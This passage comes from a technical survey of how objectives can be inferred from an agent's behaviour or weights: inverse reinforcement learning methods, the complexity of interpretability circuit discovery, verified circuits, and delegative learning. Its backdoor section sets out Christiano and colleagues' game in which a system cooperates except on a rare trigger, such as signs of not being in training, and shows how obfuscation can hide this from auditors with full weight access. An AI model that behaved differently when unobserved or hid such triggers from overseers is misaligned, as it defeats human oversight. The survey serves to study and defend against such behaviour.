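For this planner, one reward that explains the policy π is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of each action. All the others differ from it by potential-based shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) selects one of these rewards with a normalisation, such as requiring a chosen "anchor" action to earn 0 in every state. Recovery then takes three steps.

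1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π.
2. Use regression to solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + γ × the expected Q of the anchor action in the next state. The equation is linear.
3. Set the reward of each action to Q(s, a) minus the Q of the anchor action in the same state.

Suppose an agent moves between a hall and a library, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From the hall it walks to the library 80% of the time, and in the library it stays 80% of the time. The reward recovered from this behaviour depends on which action is the anchor.

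| Move | Reward if walking earns 0 | Reward if staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | −0.73 | 0 |
| Hall to library | 0 | 13.86 |
| Stay in the library | 0.73 | 0 |
| Library to hall | 0 | −13.86 |

Both columns reproduce the behaviour exactly. They also agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the world and the discount factor stay the same. The paper proves that log π is enough for such comparisons, so the observer can skip the last two steps. The columns give different predictions when the world or the discount factor changes. If the agent stopped caring about the future, it would stay in the library 67% of the time according to the first column, and leave about once in a million steps according to the second. The normalisation therefore has to be true of the agent, but the observer cannot confirm this from the behaviour. Other data can sometimes help.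 In one of the paper's simulations, a separate record of average outcomes in each state supplied the normalisation, and with 5,000 such trajectories the error was less than half that of the anchor version.

The error in the recovered reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n observations. It grows when the anchor action is rare in the data, and when the agent hardly ever takes some actions, because their probabilities are then hard to estimate. In its second step, the method uses data about every action, whereas an earlier method, DeepPQR, used only data about the anchor action. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5.

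Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for a maximum-entropy planner with some reward. So the method returns a reward even when the agent plans in a completely different way, and the observer cannot tell from the policy that this reward is wrong.

Another way to choose among the shaped rewards is a least-squares criterion, which Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their error bounds cover data from one long run of behaviour, in which successive observations are not independent. They call the chosen reward a "canonical representative" of the rewards that fit, and do not claim that it is the agent's own reward.

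Restricting the class of possible rewards can reduce the amount of data needed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that different weights always produce different behaviour. Some of the gap between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour the recovered reward produces may be unavoidable with those features. The rest shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, so halving it takes twice as much data. Under earlier guarantees, which gave 1/√n, it took four times as much. The result does not require the data to cover every state, and it holds even with infinitely many states.

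The weights can be found in two ways. The min-max method chooses the reward under which the agent comes closest to the best possible score, while the maximum-likelihood method chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. The two are equivalent in a deterministic world. In a random world, the min-max problem remains convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal, but it may use more data than necessary. Maximum likelihood might need less data, but it is no longer convex in general. It is still not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in random worlds, even those small enough to list in a table.

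### Averaging the rewards, and learning from imperfect agents

An observer with no basis for choosing a normalisation could average the rewards in the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that planning with the average reward, or "centroid", minimises the expected shortfall when every reward in a bounded part of the set is weighted equally. The paper's choice of that part favours no policy in advance and gives the average a simple formula. For an optimal agent, the average reward is 1 for the agent's action and 0 for any other, in every state the agent visits. For a maximum-entropy agent, it is log π.

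The first of these is the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate "greedy" pair. The average is easy to compute because it restates the policy. A planner that uses it in a new world tries to repeat the agent's actions in the states where the agent took them. The observer does not need to know the transition probabilities, but the data must include every state that the agent visits. If the agent visits 100 states and the rarest appears in one episode in a million, the bound for 99% confidence is about 9 million episodes.

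A more cautious observer might prefer the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall over all the rewards in the feasible set. The same paper notes that this policy is generally hard to compute even when the set is known, since finding it involves maximising a convex function.

The results so far also assume that the observer knows the planner exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how badly each agent performs. The observer watches several agents that share an objective and assumes that agent k falls at most εₖ short of the best achievable score. Each of these assumptions is a linear inequality, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form the new feasible set. A linear program with SA + S unknowns finds a reward in this set in time polynomial in S, A and the number of agents.

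Several poor agents can together reveal what a good one would do. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each agent knew about only one. They measured how far an agent that knew every portal would fall short of the best score under the recovered reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method that treated the pooled behaviour as a guide to the reward, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

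The declared limits have to be true, because if the observer overrates an agent, the inequalities can exclude the real objective. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but this practical rule has no guarantee. A limit is still a weaker assumption than a full model of the planner, and it can exclude the agent that gets every decision wrong.

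### Why these results do not contradict the hardness results

Most of these bounds depend on the number of states, and a world with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states. With 20 variables, or about a million states, Metelli and colleagues' lower bound for 5 actions, 20 steps and an accuracy of 0.1 rises from 8.7 million samples to about 860 trillion. That bound applies when the transition probabilities could be anything. An observer who has a short description of the world needs no samples to learn how it works, but the linear program still has a separate unknown for each of the 2ⁿ states.

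Kosoy's game has at least one state for every possible ciphertext, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states has time to encrypt every candidate string and find α. The theorems and the cryptography do not conflict, because their running times are measured against different quantities.

Blokpoel's cases are hard for a different reason, since they do not depend on a huge number of states. Linear inequalities are easy to solve partly because if two rewards satisfy them, so does any average of the two. Blokpoel's goals cannot be averaged this way, because each is either present or absent. One can write the clause "G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃" as the inequality G₁ + (1 − G₂) + (1 − G₃) ≥ 1. If goals could be half present, setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every clause of this length, since the left side would always be 1.5. The problem becomes NP-hard when each variable has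 to be 0 or 1. An observer who accepted any reward could explain Blokpoel's agent immediately, by rewarding whatever it did, but would not learn which goals the agent had.

Using features can make the data requirement independent of the number of states, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, but the computation can still depend on that number. To evaluate a candidate reward, their method requires the best score that any policy could achieve under it. Finding that score is a planning problem, which can take exponential time in a world with a succinct description. The method is efficient if the observer already has an efficient way to plan.

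Large systems need approximation because they have too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, a language model has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Kim and colleagues adapted their method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by replacing the table of rewards with a network and the strict inequalities with penalties. The polynomial-time guarantee covers only the version with a table. In arithmetic tasks where each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly, the trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time.

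The classification-and-regression method has error bounds for networks and other flexible models that depend on the complexity of the model instead of the number of states. But the bounds assume that the classifier learns the policy accurately and that each regression comes close to the best available fit. In Kosoy's game, the classifier would have to predict which ciphertext the Teacher will open. With unlimited computing power, it could decrypt both and learn the pattern. But if the encryption is secure, a polynomial-time classifier cannot predict the choice noticeably better than by guessing, so it cannot learn the policy accurately enough for the bounds to apply.

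## The view that access to the weights changes the problem

So far, the observer has seen only the agent's behaviour. The developer of a neural network also has its weights, and nobody who studies a human has anything comparable. This access is the main argument for interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by examining how it computes its outputs.

An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power could run the network on every possible input and learn the whole policy. This removes the obstacle in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which concerned agents that behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere. The weights may also reduce the ambiguity that remains once the policy is known. Behaviour alone could not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, but if a maze agent searches through plans and scores each one by whether it reaches something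 red, the weights contain that scoring step. In Kosoy's game, a network that plays the Teacher well from the first episode has to store α in some form.

Information in the weights may still take too long to extract. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) made this argument about brains in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They proved that even if researchers overcame the many practical obstacles to studying a brain's circuits, computing the answer would still be intractable, and so would approximating it. Researchers studying artificial networks face few of those practical obstacles.

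### Which questions about a network's parts are hard

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons that accounts for some behaviour. Interpretability researchers look for small circuits because they suspect that networks carry out many tasks in small subnetworks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard such searches are in multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form part of the transformers behind language models.

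One basic task is to find at most u neurons that, with all the others removed, still give the network's output on one particular input. This is NP-complete. The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a group contains k people who all know each other, and turns the group into a network:

1. Each person becomes a neuron, which switches on for the chosen input.
2. Each pair of acquaintances becomes a neuron, which switches on if both of its people's neurons are on.
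3. The output neuron switches on if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair neurons are on.

For k = 3, the output needs three active pair neurons. Suppose the observer asks for a circuit of eight neurons, including the input and the output. The other six must represent three pairs and the three people in those pairs, so the three people all know each other. A fast method for finding such circuits would therefore also find cliques fast.

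This network has only two hidden layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues show that it stays hard even when the number of layers, the largest weight, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all small.

They classify many other questions in the same way. Some ask only about known inputs, and others ask about every possible input.

| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
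|---|---|---|
| Which few neurons can produce the output alone? | NP-complete | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than NP |
| Which few neurons change the output if removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which few neurons, if set to their values from another input, make the network respond as it did to that input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which few neurons overlap with every circuit that can produce the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
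| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | Hard in general, tractable if the set is small | Hard in general, tractable if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Which circuit produces the output and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Open |

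The problem in the first row is harder when the circuit must match the network on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then involves exponentially many cases. For a single input, the observer can check the circuit by running it. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but fails on other inputs.

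Most of the hard questions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and methods that can get as close to its size as desired. They also rule out methods that make a small number of errors, that are right with high probability on every input, or that are always right and usually fast. These results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. The result about errors does not rule out a method that succeeds on nearly all networks. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so such a method could still fail on far more than a small number of them.

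The problem in the last row of the table is easy because a binary search solves it. The observer puts the neurons in any order and considers removing them one at a time. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so one of the removals must make the output wrong. To find it, the observer tests the network with the first half of the neurons removed, then searches the later half of the order if the output is still right and the earlier half if it is not. Repeating this for a million neurons takes about 20 tests. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, but the observer has identified one neuron that the circuit needs. Conmy and colleagues published a popular automated method in 2023 that removes components one by one. According to Adolfi and colleagues, it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind and unlikely to find minimal ones.

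Identifying which neurons respond to which inputs helps tell objectives apart. An observer of Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent could show it blue doors and red objects that are not doors, then search in polynomial time for neurons that respond only to the red objects. Finding such a neuron would show that the network represents redness, but an agent whose objective is to reach doors might also represent redness, since all the doors in its training were red.

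All the hardness results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. That evidence is indirect, since rough methods can fail even when circuits are easy to find.

### Circuits with proved guarantees

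Most circuit-finding methods test a circuit on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the circuit agrees with the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a set amount in each pixel. The method joins the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and produces both outputs. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether the two outputs always stay within a chosen tolerance of each other. The search starts with the whole network and goes through its components in order, removing each one only if the remaining circuit passes this check.

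Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled inputs. The percentages are the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Task | Components in the network | Sampling: average size | Sampling: held throughout | Sampling: time | Verified: average size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
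| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the verifier had approved every removal. They were also only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which is more informative because it shows that a small circuit with a guarantee often exists and that sampling misses it.

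The main limitation is scale. These networks have between 8 and 72 components (neurons for the digits, image filters for the other tasks), and the largest took about 50 minutes per circuit. The regions are also small. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the digit images vary five times as much, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which explains very little because it is almost the whole network.

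A circuit's behaviour also depends on what replaces the neurons outside it. Researchers usually set those neurons to zero or to their average values. When Hadad and colleagues checked such circuits against the whole range of values the missing neurons could take, between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the task and the method. All the circuits that the verifier had approved for the whole range passed, but verification took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

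Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that "minimal" can mean several things. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of its six parts are 1. Part 1 copies x₂, parts 2 and 3 copy x₁, parts 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ, and part 6 is always 0. The output therefore always equals x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Example | What it guarantees |
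|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Parts 1 to 5 | Removing at least one of the parts breaks it |
| Locally minimal | Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Parts 2 and 4 | Removing any group of parts breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | Part 1 | No working circuit is smaller |

The circuits in the last two rows give the same output on every input and have no unnecessary parts, but they describe different computations. One reads x₂ directly, while the other takes x₁ and reverses it whenever the inputs differ. The network contains both sets of parts. So even a complete description of a network, with a proof that the circuit is faithful, does not always single out one account of how the network works.

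Removing components one at a time can leave a locally minimal circuit, in which no single component can be removed but a group still can. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when the verifier covers a wide enough range of inputs and replacement values, including every mixture of those values. One pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit, from which no component or group of components can be removed.

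Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. Hadad and colleagues look for "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that does this is the smallest circuit. Finding it is NP-complete, though existing solvers often handle the problem well. In the digit network, they searched only for blocking sets of up to three neurons. This gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and some of the circuits they found matched that limit.

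The same property can make a question about all inputs easier than the corresponding question about one input, the reverse of the pattern for circuits. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies which input features are enough to settle a model's decision with a given probability. Suppose a bank approves every loan unless the applicant has debts and no guarantor, and that half of applicants have debts and half, independently, have a guarantor. If nothing is known about an applicant, the probability of approval is 75%. For an applicant who has both, learning about the debts lowers it to 50%, and learning about the guarantor raises it to 100%. An extra fact can therefore make the explanation of a single decision worse. Averaged over all applicants, the chance that another applicant with the same known facts gets the same decision is 62.5% when nothing is known, 75%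 when debts are known, and 100% when both facts are known.

Bassan and colleagues prove that adding features never lowers the average. An observer can therefore remove features one at a time until it can remove no more, all in polynomial time. This works even for neural networks if the average is over a fixed set of recorded inputs, whereas the version for a single decision is NP-hard. The averaged version could show whether a policy generally depends on colour or on shape. But an average gives little weight to rare inputs, so it could easily miss an objective that affects behaviour only on those inputs.

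### An objective that shows only on rare inputs

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study rare exceptions as a game between an attacker and a defender. They do so because an AI system might learn to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. In the game, f stands for the system that always cooperates and f* for the one that makes an exception.

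1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks an input x*, called the trigger, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

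Like an auditor with weight access, the defender has the function's full description. The defender also has the suspicious input, but no clean copy of the function for comparison. The attacker's main handicap is that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Without that rule, the two functions would be interchangeable, since the attacker could equally well have started with f* and altered it into f.

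For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how varied the possible functions are. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label the number 5 either way, but no such rule labels 5 "yes" and 8 "no".

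Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, or ε = o(1/VC). For a VC dimension of d, the best strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is larger. If d is 1,000 and the functions may differ on one input in a million, the best guarantee lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If they may differ on one input in 500, the best guarantee is 50%, which the defender can get by guessing.

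The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses the function's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. A sample that small has at most a 20% chance of including any input where f and f* disagree, so the prediction usually matches f's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. This works because an attacker who can change very few answers has to produce an unusual function, and relearning tends to remove the changes.

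If R bits are enough to specify any function in a class, the class has a VC dimension of at most R. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights and a yes-or-no output, the 98.5% guarantee would therefore hold if the exceptions covered no more than one input in 16 trillion. Each prediction would need about 3 trillion samples, and the general learning method also takes exponential time.

### When the defender has to be fast

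Some kinds of function have a polynomial-time learning algorithm, which takes random examples and, with high probability, produces a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that putting such an algorithm into the same strategy gives a polynomial-time defence for those functions. This defence only runs the function, without using any information about how it works, so it gains little from the full description.

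Reading the description can be much faster. A decision tree answers a question by checking one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf marked yes or no. If every input is equally likely, the defender can count how many different bits the tree checks for the suspicious input and flag the input if there are too many. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 17 with probability 1 in 131,072, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1% of inputs reach depth 17 or more.

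An exception, by contrast, has to be deep in the tree. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. When those inputs make up less than one in 10 billion, at least one of the two leaves must be at depth 17 or more. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose f, so its leaf in f is almost certainly shallower than that, and the deep leaf is in f*. With these numbers, the defender's error rate is at most 1% for either kind of error, and the check takes about as long as running the tree once.

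Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it uses how the function reaches its answer. They also show that the idea does not extend easily to logical formulas. Looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values on the suspicious input can fail, because they give a formula with a single exceptional input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight.

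Christiano and colleagues state that, given two assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs, expressed as Boolean circuits. These are networks of logic gates that can carry out any fixed-length computation, and are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. A few artificial neurons can imitate a logic gate, so the result also covers neural networks in the worst case.

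One assumption is that one-way functions exist. The other is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means rewriting programs without changing their behaviour, so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time test can determine which of them a rewritten version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve this under well-studied hardness assumptions.

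The proof connects the clean function to the altered one through a short chain of intermediate versions and shows that a polynomial-time defender cannot tell any version from the next. In some steps, only the function's internal workings change, and obfuscation conceals the change. In others, the answer on the trigger changes, but the defender cannot recognise the new answer as wrong because the correct one looks like a random bit to anyone without a secret key. One-way functions are enough to produce such answers. Since no single step is detectable, the defender cannot tell the clean function from the altered one either, as with the repeated episodes of Kosoy's game.

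In this proof the two functions differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ. With 256-bit inputs and a million-bit description, a defender with unlimited computing power would fail with probability below 10⁻⁶⁹. A polynomial-time defender with the same description and the same suspicious input does only negligibly better than a coin toss. The obstacle is purely computational, as in Kosoy's game, but here the observer has complete access to the function.

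Christiano and colleagues also describe a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues. The proof shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, an observer who has a model's full description but no suspicious input may be unable to tell efficiently whether someone has altered the model.

Much is unknown about function classes between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits, so a defence would have to work without learning them.

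### From functions to objectives

The detection theorems are about functions and do not mention rewards. Anyone with the weights can trivially write down a reward that explains a network, because the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair just restates what the network does. But it is hard to learn anything useful about that reward, such as whether it makes an exception for some rare input.

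A result about objectives also needs an assumption about how objectives produce functions. Suppose one agent's objective is to help its user, another's is to help except when the trigger appears, and a known planner turns these objectives into f and f*. An observer who could tell from the weights which objective an agent had would then win the detection game. If the planner can produce the obfuscated functions in the proof, no polynomial-time observer can do this reliably. This doesn't follow if f* gives its odd answer because of a planning error. Both agents then have the same objective, and an observer who told f from f* would have detected only the error.

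Finding a circuit is also not enough to identify an objective. A circuit that is sufficient to make a maze agent turn left does not show what goal the turn serves, even if a verifier has approved the circuit. But an observer might identify the objective without finding the smallest circuit, so the hardness of finding that circuit does not prove that identifying the objective is hard.

The game also differs from the worry that motivated it because its trigger is random, whereas an AI system's exceptions would arise from its architecture and training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore distrust defences based on relearning, since a similar learning process would have produced the unwanted behaviour in the first place. They see more promise in averaging the answers of many functions close to the given one, which in theory is almost as reliable as relearning and need not start from scratch.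 They are most hopeful about mechanistic defences, though they know of few examples. A detector that could recognise the step by which a network determines that it is in training might work however that step arose.

An auditor may also have the training data and a record of the training process. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who had the secret key behind the function could find the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest that the network's training history might then help an auditor as the key helps the defender, but they have not proved this.

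## The view that an observer who can intervene escapes the barrier

Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated functions can defeat an observer who holds the complete program. Kosoy's game is much less robust because it hides α only from a Student who just watches. An observer who can take part in the game learns α in one episode.

### Reading the hidden bit with one's own keys

Suppose the observer has the agent in a laboratory and plays the Gamemaster. The observer generates both key pairs, posts the public keys and keeps the private ones. When the agent posts its two ciphertexts, the observer decrypts them and chooses t₁ and t₂ at random so that the two dot products differ. The agent wants to open a ciphertext whose dot product is α, and exactly one of the two qualifies, so the agent's choice reveals α.

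In the earlier three-bit example, the agent's strings were 110 and 011. If the observer posts 100 as both t₁ and t₂, the dot products are 1 and 0. An agent with α = 1 opens the first ciphertext, and an agent with α = 0 opens the second.

The encryption remains secure throughout, and the observer does no more work than the real Gamemaster. The agent can't tell from the messages that it is being tested, because they have exactly the same distribution as those in a real episode with β = 1, though it may have other clues. The method also works on an agent that has learned the wrong value of α, since the observer's messages don't depend on what the developers intended.

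An observer who can restart the agent from a saved state doesn't need the keys. The observer records one ordinary episode, returns the agent to the moment after it posted its ciphertexts, and sends it new random strings t₁ and t₂. Each rerun has at least a one in four chance of making the agent open the ciphertext it left closed in the recording. Once that happens, the observer can compute the dot product that was missing from the recording, which is always 1 − α. Nobody can rewind a human Teacher, so Kosoy's barrier is a greater obstacle to a machine trying to learn a person's objective than to a person studying a machine.

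Some other objectives would stay hidden even from an observer who can intervene. If an agent switched to a second objective only after receiving one particular 256-bit password, an observer who could only run the agent would have to guess the password to see the second objective in action. Kosoy's game is easy to break because about half of all possible episodes, those with β = 1, reveal α to anyone who knows that β is 1.

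### Hidden changes of control

Kosoy's own way around the barrier is to have the Student sometimes take over the Teacher's role, with the environment left unchanged. The environment responds the same way whichever of them is acting. In each episode the Student picks at random among four options: act like a Teacher with α = 0, act like a Teacher with α = 1, let the real Teacher play, or play as well as its current knowledge allows. It then compares the outcomes.

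In the encryption game, about a dozen episodes of each kind are enough for this comparison to show which imitation is right. An imitation with the right value of α produces the same even mixture of opened 0s and 1s as the real Teacher. One with the wrong value produces the same dot product every time, like the earlier agent that had learned the wrong α. If β = 1 whenever the Student acts, however, the Student learns nothing from the comparison, because each imitation then produces its own value of α every time.

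Kosoy hoped to go well beyond this one case and find a polynomial-time Student that performs well in every environment that responds the same way whoever is in control. The original post gives a one-paragraph sketch of the idea and leaves the proof for later. It also acknowledges that no real environment is completely cut off from the people and machines acting in it, though an online account that either a person or an AI might be running comes close.

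### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns part of this idea into a theorem. An agent acts in an unknown environment without seeing its rewards, while an advisor knows both the environment and the reward function. At any step the agent can delegate to the advisor, and it then sees which action the advisor chooses. The environment responds the same way whoever chose the action, so the change of control is hidden, as Kosoy's escape requires.

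The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the reward. It delegates to the advisor when its estimated loss from acting alone, compared with someone who knew the truth, exceeds a threshold. According to a commenter on the post, if the advisor makes random mistakes at a fixed rate, the best threshold is proportional to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps the agent plans for. The agent then delegates at most about t^(2/3) times. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that plans for a million steps delegates when it expects to lose more than 0.01, and does so at most about 10,000 times.

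The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ on which actions are good, so the advisor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it needs 10 bits of information to identify the true one. If every delegation supplied at least 0.01 bits on average, the expected number of delegations would be at most 1,000.

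The theorem requires an advisor who chooses the best action more often than any other and rarely makes serious mistakes. The post calls this assumption unrealistically strong. It also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment, and shows that the agent then does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. The advisor may become corrupt, for example through manipulation by the agent, but only if the agent can avoid this for a long time without losing much. The advisor must also avoid corruption as if the worst possible behaviour would follow.

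*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires much less of the advisor, which only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. But it assumes the agent sees its rewards, so the agent no longer has to infer an objective. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version with explicit bounds. The regret in the table is the total reward lost over t steps, ignoring constants.

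| | Delegative IRL | Kosoy's 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent see its rewards? | No | Yes |
| Environments | Very general | Finite Markov decision processes |
| The advisor must | Favour the best action and rarely make costly mistakes | Never enter a trap, and take an optimal action with probability above some ε |
| Regret | t^(2/3) | t^(3/4) |
| Number of delegations | t^(2/3) | t^(1/4) |

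A trap is a state that permanently reduces the reward an agent can get. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In another environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot find out safely by itself, but it can watch the advisor. Kosoy's algorithm takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the algorithm has not ruled out. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor never enters traps, any action it might take is safe.

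These theorems limit how much reward the agent loses, but they do not show that it can run in polynomial time. The agent in Delegative IRL may have to weigh infinitely many hypotheses. The 2019 algorithm checks a finite list of N hypotheses, but 40 independent yes-or-no questions about the environment are enough to make N about a trillion, and the regret bound grows in proportion to N^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorems therefore show that delegation can supply the missing data, but leave open whether an agent could process it quickly enough.

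### Choosing the tasks

An observer can also learn more by choosing the situations in which the agent acts. For example, an observer who rewired the button that led to room A or room B at random could tell apart two rewards that had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how fast this can go. The agent they have in mind is a human with a fixed reward for each state, between −1 and 1. The observer designs tasks and can add payments of its own. In each task, the human starts in a random state and either stays there forever or leaves for a reference state worth 0. Suppose the library is worth 0.3 to the human:

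1. With no payment, the human stays, so the library is worth at least 0.
2. With a charge of 0.5 for being there, the human leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5.
3. With a charge of 0.25, the human stays, so it is worth at least 0.25.

Each task halves the range, and the observer can run this search for every state at once. After ten tasks it knows every reward to within 0.001, however many states there are. The only ambiguity left is a constant added to all the rewards, which never affects behaviour in these tasks. A slightly longer proof uses only changes to the environment, without payments. That version suits a trained network better, since an auditor cannot assume that payments will influence the network's behaviour.

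Each demonstration has to show what the human would do from every starting state, so its size grows with the number of states, even though the number of tasks does not. In a world with 2³⁰⁰ states, a single demonstration would be too large to record.

If the observer cannot choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward. The same task might come up every day, for example. Amin and colleagues therefore count surprises instead. In each task a machine proposes a policy, and if the policy falls short by more than ε, the human is surprised and demonstrates a better one. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards still possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. Every surprise rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the machine fits a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown reward parameters, the number of surprises is at most

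2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For ten parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 surprises. No method can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters, so when the machine does not choose the tasks, the worst-case number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d. Some aspects of the reward may still be undetermined when the surprises stop, but only those that have not mattered in the tasks so far.

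### Imperfect experts and changing worlds

Amin and colleagues assume that the human always acts optimally. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the first guarantee of this kind for an expert who makes mistakes. The expert follows a Boltzmann policy with a known β. The observer knows the transition probabilities and chooses to start each demonstration in the state where it expects to learn most about whether its own planned actions are good enough.

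The proof has two steps. As long as the observer has no policy that it can trust to fall less than ε short with probability 1 − δ, some state exists where one more demonstration is expected to supply at least a certain amount of information. The observer's initial uncertainty is finite, so the demonstrations it needs are finite too. With S states and A actions, the expected number is at most

8 ln(3) S²A⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

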